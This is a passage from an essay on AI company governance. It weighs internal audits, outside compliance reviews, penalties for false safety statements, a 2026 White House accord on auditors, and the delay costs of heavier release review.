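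The delay depends on what the auditors examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of the company's governance. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce experts and can hold up a release, and the findings soon go out of date. Auditing governance, such as who may overrule a safety committee, is cheapest and least disruptive. Audits of systems such as logs and access controls fall in between.

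Many of the failures in the intelligence record were in systems and governance, such as the FBI's missing Woods Files and uncounted filter searches. A company could therefore begin with the cheaper audits and still cover much of what went wrong at the agencies. Those audits would probably have found the customer trial in the March example, but only someone auditing the model tests would have questioned the single attempts.

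### Reviewers from outside

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside organization check whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. Supporters of these reviews expect employees to follow rules more carefully when they know a reviewer is coming. Employees may also tell an outsider about problems they have not mentioned to their managers.

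The proposal has several versions, from minimalist to comprehensive. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organization charts, board minutes and public statements. The AI company announces that a review took place and does not have to delay any release for the result. In the comprehensive version, the accountants work with technical experts, interview staff, and examine logs and test results. The AI company publishes a summary and delays certain releases until it has fixed violations in key areas.

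Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage the minimalist version as a first attempt. The intelligence record suggests it would be nearly worthless, since Stellar Wind's paperwork looked fine too. In the March example, the minutes would accurately show that the advisory board met, discussed the model and advised release.

Giving reviewers deeper access can create security risks. Homewood and colleagues describe how someone from Amazon Web Services noticed a security weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access stored data belonging to the bank Capital One. Reviewers also have a reason to be lenient with large clients, because they want to keep them. And if a company's commitments are vague enough, it can pass a review whatever it does.

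An outside reviewer could help settle what vague commitments mean in advance. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its framework required extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability, and that no independent body settles such disputes before a release. A reviewer could have asked OpenAI to clarify the wording before a launch depended on it.

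AI companies have been more comfortable with narrower checks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading companies' industry group, published guidance that described outside assessments as a complement to internal safety processes. The guidance did not cover assessments of regulatory compliance.

### Fines for false statements

Audits and reviews depend on companies telling the truth, and the law can punish those that don't. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

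That exception would protect the product team in the March example, because it honestly thought the extra run was unimportant. The threat of a fine works better against an executive who knows about the run and still tells the public that every test put the model below the threshold. Prosecutors would need to prove what the executive knew, and the gatekeeper board's dated record of its reasons would help them.

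The maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to deter a company that weighs expected fines against expected gains. If an audit catches one omission in five, hiding a result costs an average of $200,000 in fines. If launching before a rival is worth $20 million, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to make hiding the result unprofitable on average. Lawsuits, bad publicity and angry employees are further deterrents.

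Much larger fines could make companies less open. Lawyers would tell executives to publish vaguer promises and tell staff to put fewer doubts in writing. Homewood and colleagues note that a review can already create legal risk by showing that the company knew about a danger and did too little. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more severely than violations that companies promptly report.

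The rules California can enforce may also be weaker than a company's best-known promises. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The company could therefore break a promise in the scaling policy without breaking the framework the state enforces, although a false statement about it might still be illegal.

### What companies had adopted by December 2026

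In 2023 Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function. Two years later, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies complied with their safety frameworks.

Anthropic has promised the most. By May 2025, it and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to outside compliance reviews. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the trustees a way to learn what management has not told them. GovAI explains that without such a request, Anthropic must get its report reviewed only if it both has a "highly capable" model, a very high bar, and has significantly redacted the report.

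Other companies had promised less by the summer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a group that campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, urged Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit and Meta to create some way to audit its framework. It found nothing in the procedures of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that connected a crossed threshold to a release decision.

On September 29, all of these companies except G42 signed an accord with President Trump, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each signatory should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of directors that receives everyone's reports. This is quite close to what Schuett recommended. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally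 binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies agreed on dates in December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies "will aim" to have the directors' committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

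The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply. That could be useful if the auditors notice gaps early, but it could also tempt a company to ask its auditor to help write the standards, which would leave the auditor checking its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict and complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the complaint is fair, because a company that hires a friendly firm to read its organization charts could keep the same promise as one that gives demanding experts full access.

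State laws may eventually close some of these gaps. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of the most advanced AI developers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has passed laws to develop standards for auditors and keep a public register of auditors, and Virginia is studying how to license them. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised lawmakers on some of these bills. In Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes a section on independent verification.

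By early December, companies had made many more promises about audits than a year before, but the main deadlines had not arrived. The accord would give the gatekeeper board its outside reviewer and a committee to report to, but none of the accord's four layers requires a locked release system or a log of refusals.

### What heavier review costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a ten-day hold takes up 9 percent of the time between releases. Holding each of a company's 20 yearly releases for ten days would add 200 days of waiting, though many of those days would overlap. Holding only the four nearest a threshold would add 40.

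Whether a hold is worth it depends on who pays for a mistake. Suppose a ten-day delay costs the company $20 million and a bad release would do $5 billion of damage. The delay is worth it for society if it lowers the chance of a bad release by more than 0.4 percentage points. But if the company expects to pay for only $500 million of the damage, the delay is worth it for the company only if it lowers that chance by more than 4 points. Even executives who estimate the risk honestly will therefore tend to choose too little review.

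Schuett replies that rushing can be expensive for companies too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That gives companies a good reason to check for problems customers will notice on the first day. But as Trout argued, market pressure does much less to prevent rare disasters.

Review can also become form-filling, as it did for the FBI supervisors who signed Woods Files without checking them. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may behave well only around scheduled reviews. More paperwork would make this worse. A better measure of a board is how often its questions lead to another test, a new safeguard or a different decision.

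Approval requirements deter some useful work. A security team might want a new model to find flaws in hospital software before criminals do. If approval takes two weeks, the team may use an older model and miss some flaws. A log of refusals would not show this, because the team never applied. The company could ask its staff once a year what they had decided not to submit. The FBI could similarly have asked agents who stopped searching what searches they had decided not to run.

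A locked release system could make a model more dangerous by delaying a repair to a faulty safeguard. The gatekeeper board needs an emergency route that lets engineers install the repair at once and explain it within a few days. The surveillance court made a similar exception for imminent threats to life when it restricted the NSA's searches in 2009. Someone should count how often people use the route, since an executive facing a launch date may use it for changes that aren't urgent.

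The hardest objection is that careful companies will lose ground to careless ones. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some cited competitors. If the careful companies fall far enough behind, their safeguards will protect fewer people.

That is a better argument against a long pause than against a ten-day hold. Homewood and colleagues suggest that published reviews could also ease the pressure, because each company could see that its rivals were taking precautions too. OpenAI and Meta partly judge acceptable risk by what competitors have released, so a credible review of one company would give the others less of an excuse. But such a review would do nothing about a developer that refuses review or operates where no one requires it.

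Heavy review may also lock in the wrong tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes a similar problem for lawmakers, who may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait.

A company can change its review process faster than a legislature can change a law, and it could use the gatekeeper board's records to decide how. If the board held ten models for extra tests over two years and the tests never changed its decision, executives would have a decent case for holding fewer models. If the tests changed four of the ten decisions, complaints about delay would be much less convincing.
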